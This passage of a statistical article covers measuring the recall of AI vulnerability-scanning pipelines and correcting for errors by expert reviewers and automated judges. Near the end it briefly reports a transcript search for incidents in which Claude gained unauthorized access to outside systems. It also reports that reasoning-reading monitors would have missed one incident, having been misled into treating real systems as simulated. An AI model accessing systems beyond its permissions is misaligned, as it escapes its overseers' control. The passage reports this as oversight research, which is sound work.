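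Accuracy improved with four or more inspectors, and Briand and colleagues recommended the jackknife, which allows for some defects being harder to find than others. Its simplest form adds (*t* − 1)/*t* × *f*₁ to the number of defects found. *Effective Automated Decision Support for Managing Crowdtesting* (2018) cites a systematic review that ranks the jackknife and two of Chao's estimators as the most effective in software engineering. Briand and colleagues also considered correcting the bias by adding a fixed percentage based on earlier inspections, but found this unreliable.

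These results are probably optimistic for a vulnerability team, because the inspectors were different people, while repeated AI searches often use the same model. Two AI searches are also fewer than the minimum of four. But the documents were short and had few defects, and extreme estimates became less common as the number of defects rose. A large codebase might therefore avoid some of the most extreme errors, though not the tendency to underestimate.

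### Good–Turing estimates in fuzzing

A fuzzer tries millions of inputs, which provides far more data than a handful of searches. In *STADS* (2018), Marcel Böhme treats each input as a sample and each distinct behavior of the program, such as a path through its code, as a species. A singleton is a behavior that exactly one input has triggered. The Good–Turing estimate is:

chance that the next input triggers a new behavior = singletons ÷ inputs so far

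If 10 million inputs have produced 70 singletons (behaviors seen exactly once), the estimated chance that the next input produces a new behavior is 7 in a million. In one of Böhme's examples, the estimate was at that level after 12 hours and fell to 0.8 in a million after a full day. Most new behaviors are harmless, so the estimate is an upper limit on the chance that the next input reveals a vulnerability, provided the vulnerability would register as a new behavior.

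Even a 0.8-in-a-million chance of a new behavior per input means one about every 21 minutes at 1,000 inputs a second.

Good–Turing predicts what more of the same search would find, which is much easier than estimating how many flaws remain. In the five searches of the code with 80 easy and 120 hard flaws, about 27 flaws on average turn up in exactly one search. The method therefore predicts that a sixth search would find 27 ÷ 5, or about 5, new flaws, which is close to what it would actually find. Yet 93 flaws are still unseen after five searches, because each search has little chance of finding any particular one of them.

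The prediction therefore helps a team decide whether to pay for another run, but it gives little information about what an attacker with a better tool could find. *Assurances in Software Testing* (2018) explicitly limits its definition of remaining risk to an attacker whose resources and fuzzer are no better than the tester's. It also calls for more studies of how well such estimators perform.

In one such study, Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz (2021) found that the standard estimates of the chance of a new discovery were too low for modern fuzzers. When an input reaches new code, the fuzzer keeps it and tries many variations of it. These variations often trigger the same behavior again, so that behavior soon stops being a singleton. With fewer singletons, the estimates fall, and a team that relied on them could stop fuzzing too early.

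An AI search can have the same problem if the model has access to its earlier findings. An agent that has just found one missing permission check may look for similar ones and report the first one again. If the team plans to use the results for an estimate, each search should start without any earlier findings.

### Following up later discoveries

Overlap estimates depend on searches that the team runs itself. The team can also wait and see what other people find.

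Cancer screening programs use later diagnoses to estimate what they missed, because they cannot perform a biopsy on everyone with a clear scan. A cancer diagnosed after a clear scan but before the next appointment is called an interval cancer. Radiologists go back to the earlier scan and judge whether the cancer was visible. Sometimes they had missed it, and sometimes it had not yet appeared or was too small to see.

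Software makes part of this easier. A project's change history usually shows whether a flaw was already present in the version that the pipeline scanned. A follow-up could work like this:

1. At the time of the scan, save the exact version of the code, the parts searched, every candidate and every verdict.
2. Decide in advance how long to follow up and which sources to check, such as the project's security advisories and private reports to its maintainers.
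3. For each vulnerability that someone else reports, confirm that it existed in the scanned version and was within the scope of the search.
4. Match it to the saved records by root cause. The pipeline either confirmed it, rejected it, left it waiting for review, or never flagged it.

The people doing the matching should not know which answer would make the pipeline look better. Hindsight can also bias their judgment, as it does in cancer screening, where a radiologist who knows where a tumor later appeared is more likely to see signs of it in the old scan. A candidate that mentions the right file should count as a match only if it identifies the actual mistake.

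Suppose other researchers find a quarter of the 116 vulnerabilities that the invented pipeline missed, and that these are typical of all the misses.

| What the pipeline had done | All misses | Found within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Never flagged it | 80 | 20 |
| Rejected it at verification | 24 | 6 |
| Rejected it at expert review | 12 | 3 |
| Total | 116 | 29 |

The 84 confirmed vulnerabilities and 29 later discoveries give a recall of 84 out of 113, or 74%. This is an upper limit because another 87 missed vulnerabilities are still undiscovered. Counting those, the true recall is 84 out of 200, or 42%. The breakdown is more useful than the total here because it correctly suggests that screening lost most of the vulnerabilities.

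Treating the outsiders as search B in the Lincoln–Petersen formula makes sense only for the period before the pipeline's findings became public or maintainers fixed them. After that, maintainers will have fixed many of the confirmed findings, so nobody can discover them again in the current version. The overlap will be too small, and the estimate will be too high. Outside reports from the earlier period are useful evidence, including the cases described above in which maintainers had patched a flaw before Anthropic reported it.

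The two AI scans of curl in 2026 could help estimate how many vulnerabilities the first one missed. The maintainers accepted one vulnerability from the May scan and five from the November scan. If all five were already present in the version scanned in May and the May scan missed them, it found at most one in six of the vulnerabilities present. Someone could check this using curl's change history and the public May report. Curl raised its threshold for low-severity vulnerabilities between the scans, so the comparison should apply the same standard to both.

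The same method works for evaluations of AI models. When users report a failure after a model's release, the evaluators can rerun the conversation on the version they tested and check whether their automated judge had flagged similar conversations. If it had not, they can find out whether the test set lacked such conversations or the judge had rated one as harmless.

### Using hash commitments as a dated record

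A follow-up depends on records that the team cannot quietly change later. Publishing the records immediately would prevent this but would also give attackers a list of unpatched flaws. The team can instead use a hash commitment, which means publishing a short code computed from the records now and the records themselves later. Even a tiny change to the records would produce a completely different code, so anyone can then recalculate the code and confirm that the records existed, word for word, on the earlier date.

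Anthropic keeps a public ledger of this kind for Claude's findings. Each hashed document includes the code version, the flaw's location, the time of discovery, a technical description and the steps to reproduce the flaw. Before Anthropic notifies the maintainer, the ledger shows only the hash and the date of the commitment. Anthropic never removes a hash, even if it withdraws the finding.

If an outsider later publishes the same flaw, the ledger can prove that Claude had found it by the commitment date. The discovery time inside the document is Anthropic's own record, so the ledger doesn't verify it. Editing a finding produces a new hash and a new entry, so a fair comparison would use the earliest version that identified the flaw.

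The ledger is less useful for measuring misses. Anthropic describes its commitments as covering findings, not candidates that verification rejected. When an outsider reports a flaw missing from such a ledger, readers cannot tell whether the pipeline rejected it or never flagged it. A project where the scan found nothing would have no entry, even if the scan missed many flaws.

Three additions would make a ledger suitable for follow-up:

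- A commitment for every scan, recording the project, the version, the parts searched and the settings, even if the scan found nothing.
- A commitment for each candidate, including the rejects, with a random number added so that nobody can test guesses about a short report against its hash.
- A further commitment to each verdict when a stage makes it, so that the team cannot later claim that a rejected flaw was still awaiting review.

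A team can still mislead readers if it chooses which ledger entries to reveal. It could commit to thousands of vague guesses and publish only those that turned out to be right. Readers should look at how many commitments remain unrevealed, and an independent auditor could check a random sample of them.

### Delay, unequal scrutiny and publicity

A recent scan tends to look better than an old one because other researchers have had less time to find what it missed. If they find 11 of the invented pipeline's misses in the first year, 29 by the third and 40 by the fifth, its apparent recall will fall from 88% to 74% and then 68%. A team comparing two pipelines should use the same length of follow-up for both and allow for the months that can pass between a discovery and its publication.

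Scrutiny varies even more. Many researchers study curl and Firefox, while a small library that thousands of programs use may get no attention. If nobody reports more flaws in that library, the pipeline may have found everything, or no one else may have searched. Outsiders also tend to find easier flaws and to publish the ones that earn a reward or recognition, and criminals do not publish theirs. As more researchers use the same few AI models, their searches will increasingly miss the same flaws that the original pipeline missed.

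Publicity can distort the result in either direction. A report of one serious flaw may attract researchers to the same part of the program, where they find several others. This makes the pipeline look worse there than in code that got no attention. But an announcement that AI has scanned a project may persuade some researchers to look elsewhere, which would hide the flaws the AI missed.

A team can avoid much of this by arranging some of the follow-up itself. It could randomly choose some of the projects it scanned and pay outside experts to spend the same number of hours on each, using different tools. It could also rescan the original versions when a much better model becomes available. Neither approach would find everything, but both would give obscure projects the same scrutiny as famous ones, without the team having to wait years for someone else to look.

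## Correcting for mistakes by experts and automated judges

Reject samples, overlap estimates and follow-ups all rely on someone to decide which findings are real, and that person can be wrong. In the invented pipeline, the experts rejected 12 real vulnerabilities and accepted 4 false ones. If a team assumes the experts' verdicts are correct, both kinds of mistake will affect its estimates.

### Why experts disagree

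Experts often judge a flaw without knowing how people use the software. Elastic's *Agents vs. agents* describes how the search-software company checks reports from outside researchers. Several Elastic products send web requests to addresses that a user supplies, which can easily look like a flaw. Elastic counts this as a flaw only if the request bypasses a security control or comes from a user who should not be able to make it. Experts can also agree on what the code does but assume different attackers, which was the main problem with the Mythos scan of curl.

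Experts also have limited time to review reports. A senior engineer at Elastic spends 30 to 60 minutes on a typical report, and the company received more reports in the first half of 2026 than in 2024 and 2025 combined.

A persuasive report can mislead a hurried reviewer. Elastic considers a report's framing of its finding the biggest source of wrong verdicts by both people and AI. Liu and Gao summarize research on automation bias, which found that people accept wrong advice from automated aids and overlook problems the aids don't flag. Explanations can make people rely on an aid even more, but asking people to decide before they see the aid's recommendation helps reduce overreliance. Reviewers should therefore record their own verdict before they read the AI's.

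Zhang and Chen (2026), in *VulValidate*, compare two earlier studies whose researchers had checked the same 70 functions from a dataset of supposedly vulnerable code. The two groups reached the same verdict on 77.1% of them, but would have agreed on 48.9% by chance. Cohen's kappa adjusts for this:

kappa = (0.771 − 0.489) ÷ (1 − 0.489) = 0.55

A kappa of 0 means no more agreement than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement. The two studies asked slightly different questions, which may explain some of the gap.

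Experts also rate the same vulnerability differently at different times. Wunder, Kurtz and colleagues (2023), in *Shedding Light on CVSS Scoring Inconsistencies*, asked 196 users of CVSS, the standard system for scoring severity from 0 to 10, to rate common vulnerabilities. Nine months later, 59 of them rated the same vulnerabilities again, and 68% gave a different severity. Because that figure is a share of people, the share of ratings that changed may be lower. For example, if each person rated four vulnerabilities and one change was enough to count, a 25% chance of changing each rating would produce a figure of about 68%. Even so, a count that includes only serious vulnerabilities could change noticeably if the same experts repeated their work.

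### Why 85% agreement can hide rejected reports

Elastic built an AI system to make a first assessment of each report. Claude analyzes the report in eight steps, and a separate AI review challenges its conclusions. On 764 past reports, the system agreed with the engineers' decisions 85% of the time, so it disagreed on about 115. Elastic does not say how many of those were valid reports that the system rejected, so the number could be anywhere from none to all of them.

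High agreement is easy to achieve when most reports are invalid. If the engineers had accepted 15% of the reports, a system that rejected everything would also have agreed with them 85% of the time.

Elastic gives more detail for a sample of 300 reports, on which the system reached 84% accuracy and 68% precision after five rounds of changes. That accuracy implies 48 errors, but Elastic does not say how many reports the system accepted, so readers cannot calculate how many of the errors were false positives and how many were false negatives.

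| Reports accepted by the AI | Invalid reports accepted | Valid reports rejected | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 19 | 29 | 59% |
| 90 | 29 | 19 | 76% |
| 120 | 38 | 10 | 89% |

The middle row may be closest, because the system rejects roughly 70% of reports in ordinary use, but the sample may have had a different mix. Elastic reports that a larger test revealed more wrongful rejections than expected for cross-site scripting, a type of flaw that lets an attacker's code run in another user's browser.

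An engineer makes the final decision on every report, so Elastic argues that the system's accuracy "affects efficiency, not safety". This seems too optimistic, because the system is meant to let engineers decide in minutes, and an engineer who reads the AI's rejection first may defer to it.

*LLM-based Code Auditing by Inferring and Evaluating Developer Assumptions* (2026) shows that a judge's errors can be one-sided. Its AI judge decided whether findings matched known vulnerabilities, and agreed with two human annotators on 48 of 50 findings. In both disagreements, the judge had rejected a valid match. The researchers then checked every match the judge had accepted and found one error, but they did not check all of its rejections. The 50-finding sample suggests that the judge wrongly rejected about 4% of all findings, with an interval of 0.5% to 14%.

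Other judges are sometimes too lenient. *VulInstruct* (2025) reports that a GPT-5 judge and human evaluators disagreed on 9 of 50 cases. The judge sometimes accepted an explanation that was related to the flaw but imprecise. Some disagreements came from a few wrong labels in the dataset rather than from errors by the judge.

### The Rogan–Gladen correction

To correct a count for these mistakes, a team needs two rates. Sensitivity is the share of real findings that the reviewers accept, which is the same as stage recall. Specificity is the share of false findings that they reject, and one minus specificity is their false-alarm rate. The share they accept overall is:

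observed share = true share × sensitivity + (1 − true share) × (1 − specificity)

In 1978, Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen rearranged this to estimate the true share:

true share = (observed share + specificity − 1) ÷ (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

The invented pipeline's experts accepted 84 of 96 real vulnerabilities (87.5%) and rejected 30 of 34 false candidates (88.2%). They accepted 88 of 130 candidates overall, or 67.7%. The formula gives:

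(0.677 + 0.882 − 1) ÷ (0.875 + 0.882 − 1) = 0.738

That comes to 96 of the 130, which is the correct number. A real team would have to estimate the two rates from findings it already knows to be real or false, such as planted flaws and planted false alarms.

The denominator, called Youden's J, is the difference between how often reviewers accept real findings and how often they accept false ones. The correction becomes unreliable when J is small. If reviewers accept 60% of real findings and 50% of false ones, J is 0.1, and an error of one percentage point in the observed share moves the estimate by ten points. When J is zero, the verdicts contain no information about which findings are real, and the formula fails because it divides by zero.

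The formula can also give impossible answers. If reviewers have a 2% false-alarm rate but accept only 1% of a batch, the estimated true share is negative. The team should then report zero as the estimate, along with an upper limit.

### Small errors among the rejects

A 2% false-alarm rate among reviewers has little effect on the 130 candidates that passed verification, because only 34 of them are false. It matters much more for the 870 candidates that verification rejected, of which 24 are real and 846 are false. If reviewers re-examine all 870 and recognize every real flaw, they will also accept about 17 of the false ones, so the team will count about 41 misses instead of 24.

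| Reviewers' false-alarm rate | False candidates accepted | Apparent misses | Apparent recall of verification |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 24 | 80% |
| 1% | 8 | 32 | 75% |
| 2% | 17 | 41 | 70% |
| 5% | 42 | 66 | 59% |

The Rogan–Gladen formula corrects the 41 apparent misses back to 24 if the team knows that the false-alarm rate is exactly 2%. But if the team estimated that rate from a test in which reviewers accepted 4 of 200 known false candidates, the exact 95% interval is about 0.6% to 5.0%, or between 5 and 43 false acceptances among the 846. The 41 apparent misses could therefore include anywhere from 0 to 36 real flaws.

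### Getting a second opinion

Having another expert re-examine the 41 accepted candidates takes much less work than measuring the false-alarm rate precisely. Even if the second expert accepts 10% of false candidates, and provided the two experts' mistakes are unrelated, only about 2 of the 17 false ones will remain. But this check can only lower the count. To find real flaws that the first reviewers rejected, the second expert also needs to review a random sample of the other 829 candidates, mixed in with the 41 and with the earlier verdicts hidden.

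Two reviewers who see the same evidence may agree more often than they should. Zhang and Chen had an AI agent check 35,849 supposedly vulnerable functions by trying to trigger each flaw. They then reviewed 581 of these cases without knowing the agent's decisions. Their reviews supported 545 of the decisions, contradicted 12 and found insufficient evidence for 24.

In one dataset, the reviewers supported 191 of 200 decisions by the agent, or 95.5%. Yet the agent's decisions matched two earlier human studies on only 77% and 68% of functions from the same dataset. The reviewers had used the agent's evidence and rules, whereas the earlier researchers had used neither.

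Many of the outside disagreements were about what to count. The agent and one of the earlier studies disagreed on 21 functions. The agent had confirmed a defect in 17 that the researchers considered secure. The researchers thought that the reported flaw was in a different function in 7 of those 17 cases, and that the original code change was not a security fix in the other 10. The 95.5% is therefore good evidence that the agent followed its own rules, but weaker evidence that another team would have reached the same count.

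The "insufficient evidence" option is worth copying. Reviewers chose it for two-thirds of the 36 decisions they did not support. Forcing them to choose between real and false would have turned those uncertain cases into errors in one direction or the other.

### Estimating errors when nobody knows the truth

Sometimes a team has no reviewer reliable enough to provide the right answers. In 1980, Siu Hui and Stephen Walter showed how to estimate the error rates of two imperfect tests without knowing the right answers. Their method is a latent-class model, which treats the true status of each item as hidden. To use it, a team needs two groups of items with different proportions of real vulnerabilities.

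Suppose reviewers A and B both examine 400 candidates that survived a filter and 450 that it rejected.

| Verdicts | Survivors | Rejects |
|---|---|---|
| Both accept | 145 | 38 |
| Only A accepts | 45 | 27 |
| Only B accepts | 35 | 42 |
| Both reject | 175 | 343 |

Three counts in each column are free to vary, since the fourth follows from the total. These six counts are just enough to find six unknowns: each reviewer's sensitivity and specificity, and the number of real vulnerabilities in each group. Solving for them shows that A accepts 90% of real vulnerabilities and 5% of false candidates, B accepts 80% of real vulnerabilities and 10% of false candidates, and the groups contain 200 and 50 real vulnerabilities. A second solution swaps "real" and "false", but the team can rule it out if it knows that the reviewers do better than chance.

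The model assumes that each reviewer is equally accurate in both groups, which is doubtful here because the real flaws that a filter rejects are often harder to recognize. It also assumes conditional independence, meaning that among candidates with the same true status, A's verdict is unrelated to B's.

The second assumption can fail without any sign in the data. Suppose 40 of the supposedly false rejects are real flaws so subtle that both reviewers treat them exactly like false candidates. The table would be the same, and the model would still estimate 50 real flaws among the rejects when there were 90. It would also still put A's sensitivity at 90%, although A had accepted only about 52% of the real flaws in that group.

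False reports that fool both reviewers inflate the estimate instead. Either problem is more likely if the reviewers use the same AI model, read the same persuasive report or require the same kind of proof. Adding a third reviewer gives 14 free counts for 8 unknowns, so a poor fit can reveal some kinds of dependence. But adding reviewers doesn't help with real flaws that all of them treat as false. For those, the team would need planted flaws or a stronger method of checking.

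### Automated judges in tests of AI models

*Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025) compared an automated judge with two safety experts on 270 answers from AI models. The judge missed 26 unsafe answers and wrongly flagged 10 safe ones. The paper reports a false negative rate of 9.6% and concludes that the judge misses 1 in 10 violations.

That rate divides the 26 misses by all 270 answers, including the safe ones. The judge's precision of 94.4% implies that it correctly flagged about 169 unsafe answers. With the 26 misses, there were about 195 unsafe answers, and the judge missed 13% of them. Similarly, the reported false positive rate of 3.7% is 10 out of 270, but only about 75 answers were safe, so the judge wrongly flagged 13% of those.

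The paper also concludes that its measured rates of unsafe answers are lower bounds. This is true of the sample, in which the judge flagged about 66% of answers and the experts about 72%. But Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that an uncorrected judge overestimates whenever the true share is below this threshold:

(1 − specificity) ÷ (2 − sensitivity − specificity)

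With these error rates, the threshold is about 50%. A model that gave unsafe answers 10% of the time would appear to do so about 21% of the time.

### How uncertainty about the judge widens the interval

Correcting the estimate is not enough, because the judge's error rates are themselves estimates. Lee and colleagues use a standard error that includes this uncertainty:

standard error = √[*o*(1 − *o*)/*n* + (1 − *t*)² × *c*(1 − *c*)/*m*₀ + *t*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*m*₁] ÷ (*s* + *c* − 1)

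Here *o* is the share of *n* transcripts that the judge flags, *t* is the corrected share, and *s* and *c* are the judge's sensitivity and specificity. To measure the judge's accuracy, people have labeled *m*₀ transcripts as harmless and *m*₁ as failures.

Suppose a judge flags 500 of 10,000 transcripts. On transcripts that people had already labeled, it flagged 80 of 100 failures and 8 of 400 harmless ones. Correcting for these error rates gives an estimated failure rate of 3.8%, or about 385 failures. Treating the error rates as exact gives a 95% interval of about 330 to 440 failures. Including the uncertainty in those rates widens the interval to about 200 to 570. Lee and colleagues also adjust for small samples, which shifts it to about 170 to 550.

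Most of the uncertainty comes from having only 400 harmless transcripts to measure the false-alarm rate. Screening 100,000 transcripts instead of 10,000 would barely narrow the interval. Labeling more harmless transcripts would help much more.

*On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) handles the same problem by simulation. Its judge, GPT-5.4, compared 65,704 pairs of comments on scientific papers, but the researchers had measured its accuracy on only 164 pairs. They recalculated the corrected share 10,000 times, each time drawing new error rates and a new sample of papers, so the resulting interval includes uncertainty from both.

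In simulations by Lee and colleagues with 1,000 test items and 200 labeled ones, the corrected 95% intervals contained the true value about 95% of the time, while the uncorrected intervals almost never did. The correction also reduced bias for all six chatbots on a benchmark of people's preferences between pairs of answers. But none of the seven judges they assessed on that benchmark was accurate enough to be worth using, because the same number of human labels alone would have given a more precise estimate.

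### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) uses human labels more efficiently. People label a random sample of the transcripts, and the team subtracts the judge's average error in that sample from its overall result:

estimate = judge's share in the other transcripts − (judge's share in the sample − people's share in the sample)

If the judge flags 5.0% of the other transcripts and 5.2% of the sample, while people find failures in 4.0% of the sample, the estimate is 5.0% − 1.2%, or 3.8%. A refinement called PPI++ adds a weight, λ, to control how much the judge affects the result:

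estimate = people's share in the sample + λ × (judge's share in the other transcripts − judge's share in the sample)

A weight of 0 ignores the judge, and a weight of 1 gives ordinary PPI. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, prove that PPI is more precise than the Rogan–Gladen correction in large samples. Applying their formulas to the same judge, with people labeling a random 500 of the 10,000 transcripts, gives:

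| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Human labels alone | 0.86 |
| Rogan–Gladen | 0.95 |
| PPI | 0.77 |
| PPI++ with the best weight | 0.64 |

Here the Rogan–Gladen correction gives a less precise estimate than using the human labels alone. Without a judge, people would have to label about 900 transcripts to match the precision of PPI++. With yes-or-no verdicts and a large sample, PPI++ is equivalent to estimating failures separately among flagged and unflagged transcripts, as in the Begg–Greenes example.

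PPI needs the labeled transcripts to be a random sample of the ones under test. Lee and colleagues show that it becomes biased if failures are more common in the labeled set, whereas the Rogan–Gladen estimate does not, as long as the judge's error rates stay the same. PPI++ is therefore the better choice when people can label a new random sample, while Rogan–Gladen is better suited to reusing an old set of labels with a different mix of failures.

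That condition can fail badly. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used Mistral Large to judge two models' answers to biology questions. Gemma 3's true accuracy was 4.8 percentage points higher than Qwen 2.5's, but the judge's J was only 0.09 for Gemma's answers, compared with 0.38 for Qwen's.

| Method | Estimated lead of Gemma over Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
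|---|---|---|
| Uncorrected judge | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan–Gladen, same error rates for both models | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan–Gladen, separate error rates | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

Using the same error rates for both models made a wrong answer much worse. PPI++ identified the better model, but its interval still excluded the true difference. Fiedler recommends reporting J for each model and drawing a weaker conclusion when J is low or differs between models. A vulnerability team would face the same problem if it measured its experts' accuracy on memory errors and applied the results to logic flaws.

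### Searching for rare incidents

None of these corrections works well when only a few failures are known. In September 2026, Anthropic described a search of about 481 million transcripts for cases in which Claude had gained unauthorized access to outside systems. An initial scan flagged 9.2 million transcripts with signs of internet access, and Claude reviewed them. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others of similar or worse severity.

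Finding all four flaws is consistent with a true recall as low as 47% (one-sided 95% limit). These four, like historical flaws, may also be easier to find than any that remain. Even a 0.1% false-alarm rate in Claude's review would produce about 9,200 false reports, so a judge for such a search needs very high specificity as well as high sensitivity.

Anthropic also tested monitors that read a model's reasoning after the fact. They would have missed the incident that worried Anthropic most, because the model's reasoning led them to classify the systems as simulated. Separate copies of the same model were much more likely to recognize signs of a real system when Anthropic showed them individual outputs from those systems without the earlier reasoning.

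## Combining the estimates and reporting the result

The team running the invented pipeline can now estimate the pipeline's end-to-end recall. It re-examined the 88 confirmed findings and judged 84 of them real. It also found 12 real vulnerabilities among the experts' 42 rejects, and the sample of 200 verification rejects implies another 26.1. Screening therefore flagged about 84 + 12 + 26.1 = 122.1 real vulnerabilities.

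Screening also flagged 30 of the 50 planted flaws, or 60%. If it flags natural flaws at the same rate:

estimated total = 122.1 ÷ 0.60 = about 204

estimated recall = 84 ÷ 204 = 41%

The true figures are 200 and 42%. The planted flaws alone gave an end-to-end recall of 42%, with an interval of 28% to 57%. The combined estimate uses planted flaws only to measure screening, where counting missed natural flaws would take too much work, and measures the two filters on natural flaws. It therefore depends less on how realistic the planted flaws are. The two estimates don't independently confirm each other, though, because both use the same screening result of 30 out of 50 planted flaws.

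### Carrying the uncertainty through

Screening flagged 30 of 50 planted flaws, so its recall could plausibly be from 45% to 74%. That uncertainty alone puts end-to-end recall between 31% and 51%. The reject sample is consistent with 12 to 52 real flaws among the 870 rejects, which alone puts end-to-end recall between 34% and 47%. The combined range should be narrower than the 26% to 57% given by taking the worst and best of both, because both measurements are unlikely to be that far off in the same direction.

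A simulation combines the two errors properly. Webber (2012), in *Approximate Recall Confidence Intervals*, recommends a method for document searches that extends easily to planted flaws:

1. Draw a plausible share of real flaws among the rejects from a beta distribution with parameters 6.5 and 194.5. These are the 6 real and 194 false candidates in the sample, plus a half each.
2. Use that share to draw the number of real flaws among the 670 rejects nobody re-examined, and add the 6 already found.
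3. Draw a plausible screening recall from a beta distribution with parameters 30.5 and 20.5, for the 30 planted flaws that screening flagged and the 20 it missed.
4. Calculate recall as 84 × screening recall ÷ (96 + real flaws among the verification rejects).
5. Repeat many thousands of times and take the middle 95% of the results.

One draw might give 33 real flaws among the rejects and a screening recall of 55%, which makes end-to-end recall 36%. Over many draws, the interval for end-to-end recall is about 30% to 52%.

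The shortcut of adding and subtracting 1.96 standard errors is unreliable here too. In Webber's simulations of large legal searches, these 95% intervals contained the true recall only 86% of the time on average, compared with 95% for the recommended method. For one real search, the shortcut gave an upper limit of 107%, although recall cannot exceed 100%.

The planted test contributes about 70% of the variance here, so the team should improve it first. The figures in the table are correct only if any new data show the same rates as the old.

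| Extra work | 95% interval for recall | Width in points |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30% to 52% | 22 |
| Re-examine 200 more rejects | 31% to 51% | 20 |
| Re-examine all 670 remaining rejects | 32% to 50% | 18 |
| Plant 150 more flaws | 33% to 48% | 15 |
| Plant 150 more and re-examine all 670 | 37% to 46% | 9 |

The additional planted flaws only need to go through screening, so they take none of the experts' time. The team should decide how many to plant before it sees any results. *Certifying One-Phase Technology-Assisted Reviews* (2021) warns that an interval is biased if it is calculated from the same sample the reviewers used to decide when to stop. A team that kept planting flaws until the result looked good would bias its interval in the same way.

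### If natural flaws are harder to find

The interval of 30% to 52% covers only chance variation in the samples, not any difference in difficulty between planted and natural flaws. The team can allow for such a difference by recalculating the result under different assumptions about its size.

| How often screening flags natural flaws, compared with planted ones | Estimated total | Recall | 95% interval |
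|---|---|---|---|
| 1.25 times as often | 163 | 52% | 38% to 65% |
| Equally often | 204 | 41% | 30% to 52% |
| Three-quarters as often | 271 | 31% | 23% to 39% |
| Half as often | 407 | 21% | 15% to 26% |
| A quarter as often | 814 | 10% | 8% to 13% |

If natural flaws are half as easy to flag, the whole interval lies below the original one. The assumption about difficulty therefore matters more than any of the extra work in the previous table. The two filters' own recall, about 69%, limits the upper end regardless of this assumption, but the lower end has no such limit.

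Historical flaws can help in choosing between the rows. If screening flags 60% of planted flaws but only 40% of historical ones, a ratio of two-thirds is a sensible starting point. That lowers recall to about 28%, or less if the historical flaws were also easier to detect than most. If searches with similar strengths give an overlap estimate well above 204, that would also suggest that the planted flaws were too easy.

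Medical researchers use a similar analysis when some patients never get a definitive test. *Verification Bias* (Alonzo, 2014) describes a method that plots every combination of sensitivity and specificity the data allow. In one study of a heart scan, only 78 of 487 patients had the definitive test, and most of those had a positive scan. Correction lowered the estimated sensitivity from 74.1% to 24.0%. The uncorrected combination of sensitivity and specificity fell outside the plotted region, so it was inconsistent with any assumption about the untested patients.

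### Why a higher count may not mean a better model

Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos finds 271 Firefox flaws* (2026) reports that scanning Firefox with Claude Opus 4.6 led to fixes for 22 security bugs, compared with 271 from Mythos. This twelvefold difference does not measure the model's improvement alone, because the search method also changed. After fixing the first bugs Anthropic sent, Mozilla built its own search system and ran it on many machines in parallel. Mozilla credits the improvement to both more capable models and much better techniques for using them.

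Mozilla also ran its new system with Opus 4.6 before it had access to Mythos. The number of bugs found in that period would be a fairer comparison than the 22, but Mozilla doesn't give it.

Several changes can alter a count, and they affect recall differently.

| Change | Confirmed count | End-to-end recall |
|---|---|---|
| Screening flags more real flaws | Rises | Rises |
| Experts accept more false findings | Rises | Stays the same |
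| More reviewers work through a backlog | Rises | Rises, with no change in the model |
| The team scans more code | Rises | Could rise or fall |
| Earlier searches removed the easy flaws | Falls | Falls, with no change in the model |

Anthropic's dashboard shows how strongly the number of confirmed findings depends on how many are reviewed. Between May 22 and November 2, 2026, confirmed findings rose from 1,726 to 6,009, while reviewed findings rose from 1,900 to 6,376. If reviewers had confirmed the same share as in May, they would have confirmed about 5,790 of the 6,376, so extra reviewing accounts for roughly 95% of the increase.

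A count can rise while recall on the same code falls. Suppose the invented pipeline switches to a weaker screening model in its second year and loosens its verification stage. The experts then have many more candidates to read, and they accept real and false ones at the same rates as before.

| | First year | Second year |
|---|---|---|
| Real flaws in the code | 200 | 200 |
| Real flaws flagged by screening | 120 | 100 |
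| Candidates passing verification | 130 (96 real) | 290 (90 real) |
| Confirmed findings | 88 (84 real) | 103 (79 real) |
| Precision | 95.5% | 76.7% |
| Recall | 42% | 39.5% |

The headline count rises by 17%, although the pipeline finds five fewer real vulnerabilities. If the team published its counts for every stage, an outsider could see one warning sign, the fall in the confirmation share from 67.7% to 35.5%.

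Removing easy flaws has the opposite effect. In the earlier example with 80 easy flaws and 120 hard ones, a single search finds about 62. If maintainers fix those, an identical search will find only about 22 more. The tool's recall will fall from 31% of the original flaws to 16% of the remaining ones, although the tool has not changed. *STARD 2015 guidelines for reporting diagnostic accuracy studies* (Cohen, Korevaar and colleagues, 2016) makes the same point about medical tests, whose accuracy varies with the patients and with any testing they have already had. Mythos was at this disadvantage in Firefox, where Mozilla had already fixed the bugs that Opus found.

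### Comparing two models fairly

To compare screening models, a team can run both on the same version of the code and keep everything after screening the same:

1. Give both models the same budget and prevent each from seeing the other's findings.
2. Rewrite the candidates in a common format, remove the models' names and shuffle them together.
3. Send all of them through the same verifier and the same experts, under one counting rule.
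4. Match the confirmed findings by root cause only after the experts have given their verdicts.
5. Re-examine the confirmed findings and a random sample of each model's rejects.

Suppose the old model ends up with 84 real confirmed vulnerabilities and the new one with 105, including 63 that both found. Each model's recall is its number of real findings divided by the same unknown total, so the total cancels:

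recall of the new model ÷ recall of the old model = 105 ÷ 84 = 1.25

The new model found 105 vulnerabilities and the old model found 84, so the new model found 25% more, whether the code contains 200 vulnerabilities or 2,000. The uncertainty in this ratio comes mainly from the vulnerabilities that only one model found, which number 21 for the old model and 42 for the new one. The logarithm of the ratio has an approximate standard error of √[(21 + 42) ÷ (84 × 105)], or 0.085, which gives a 95% interval of 1.06 to 1.48 for the ratio.

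Cancer researchers compare screening tests in the same way. *A Novel Design for Estimating Relative Accuracy of Screening Tests* describes a design in which every patient gets both screening tests, but only those with at least one positive result get the definitive test. The biostatistician M. S. Pepe compares such studies to case-control studies, which can show how much a risk factor multiplies the risk of a disease but not how common the disease is.

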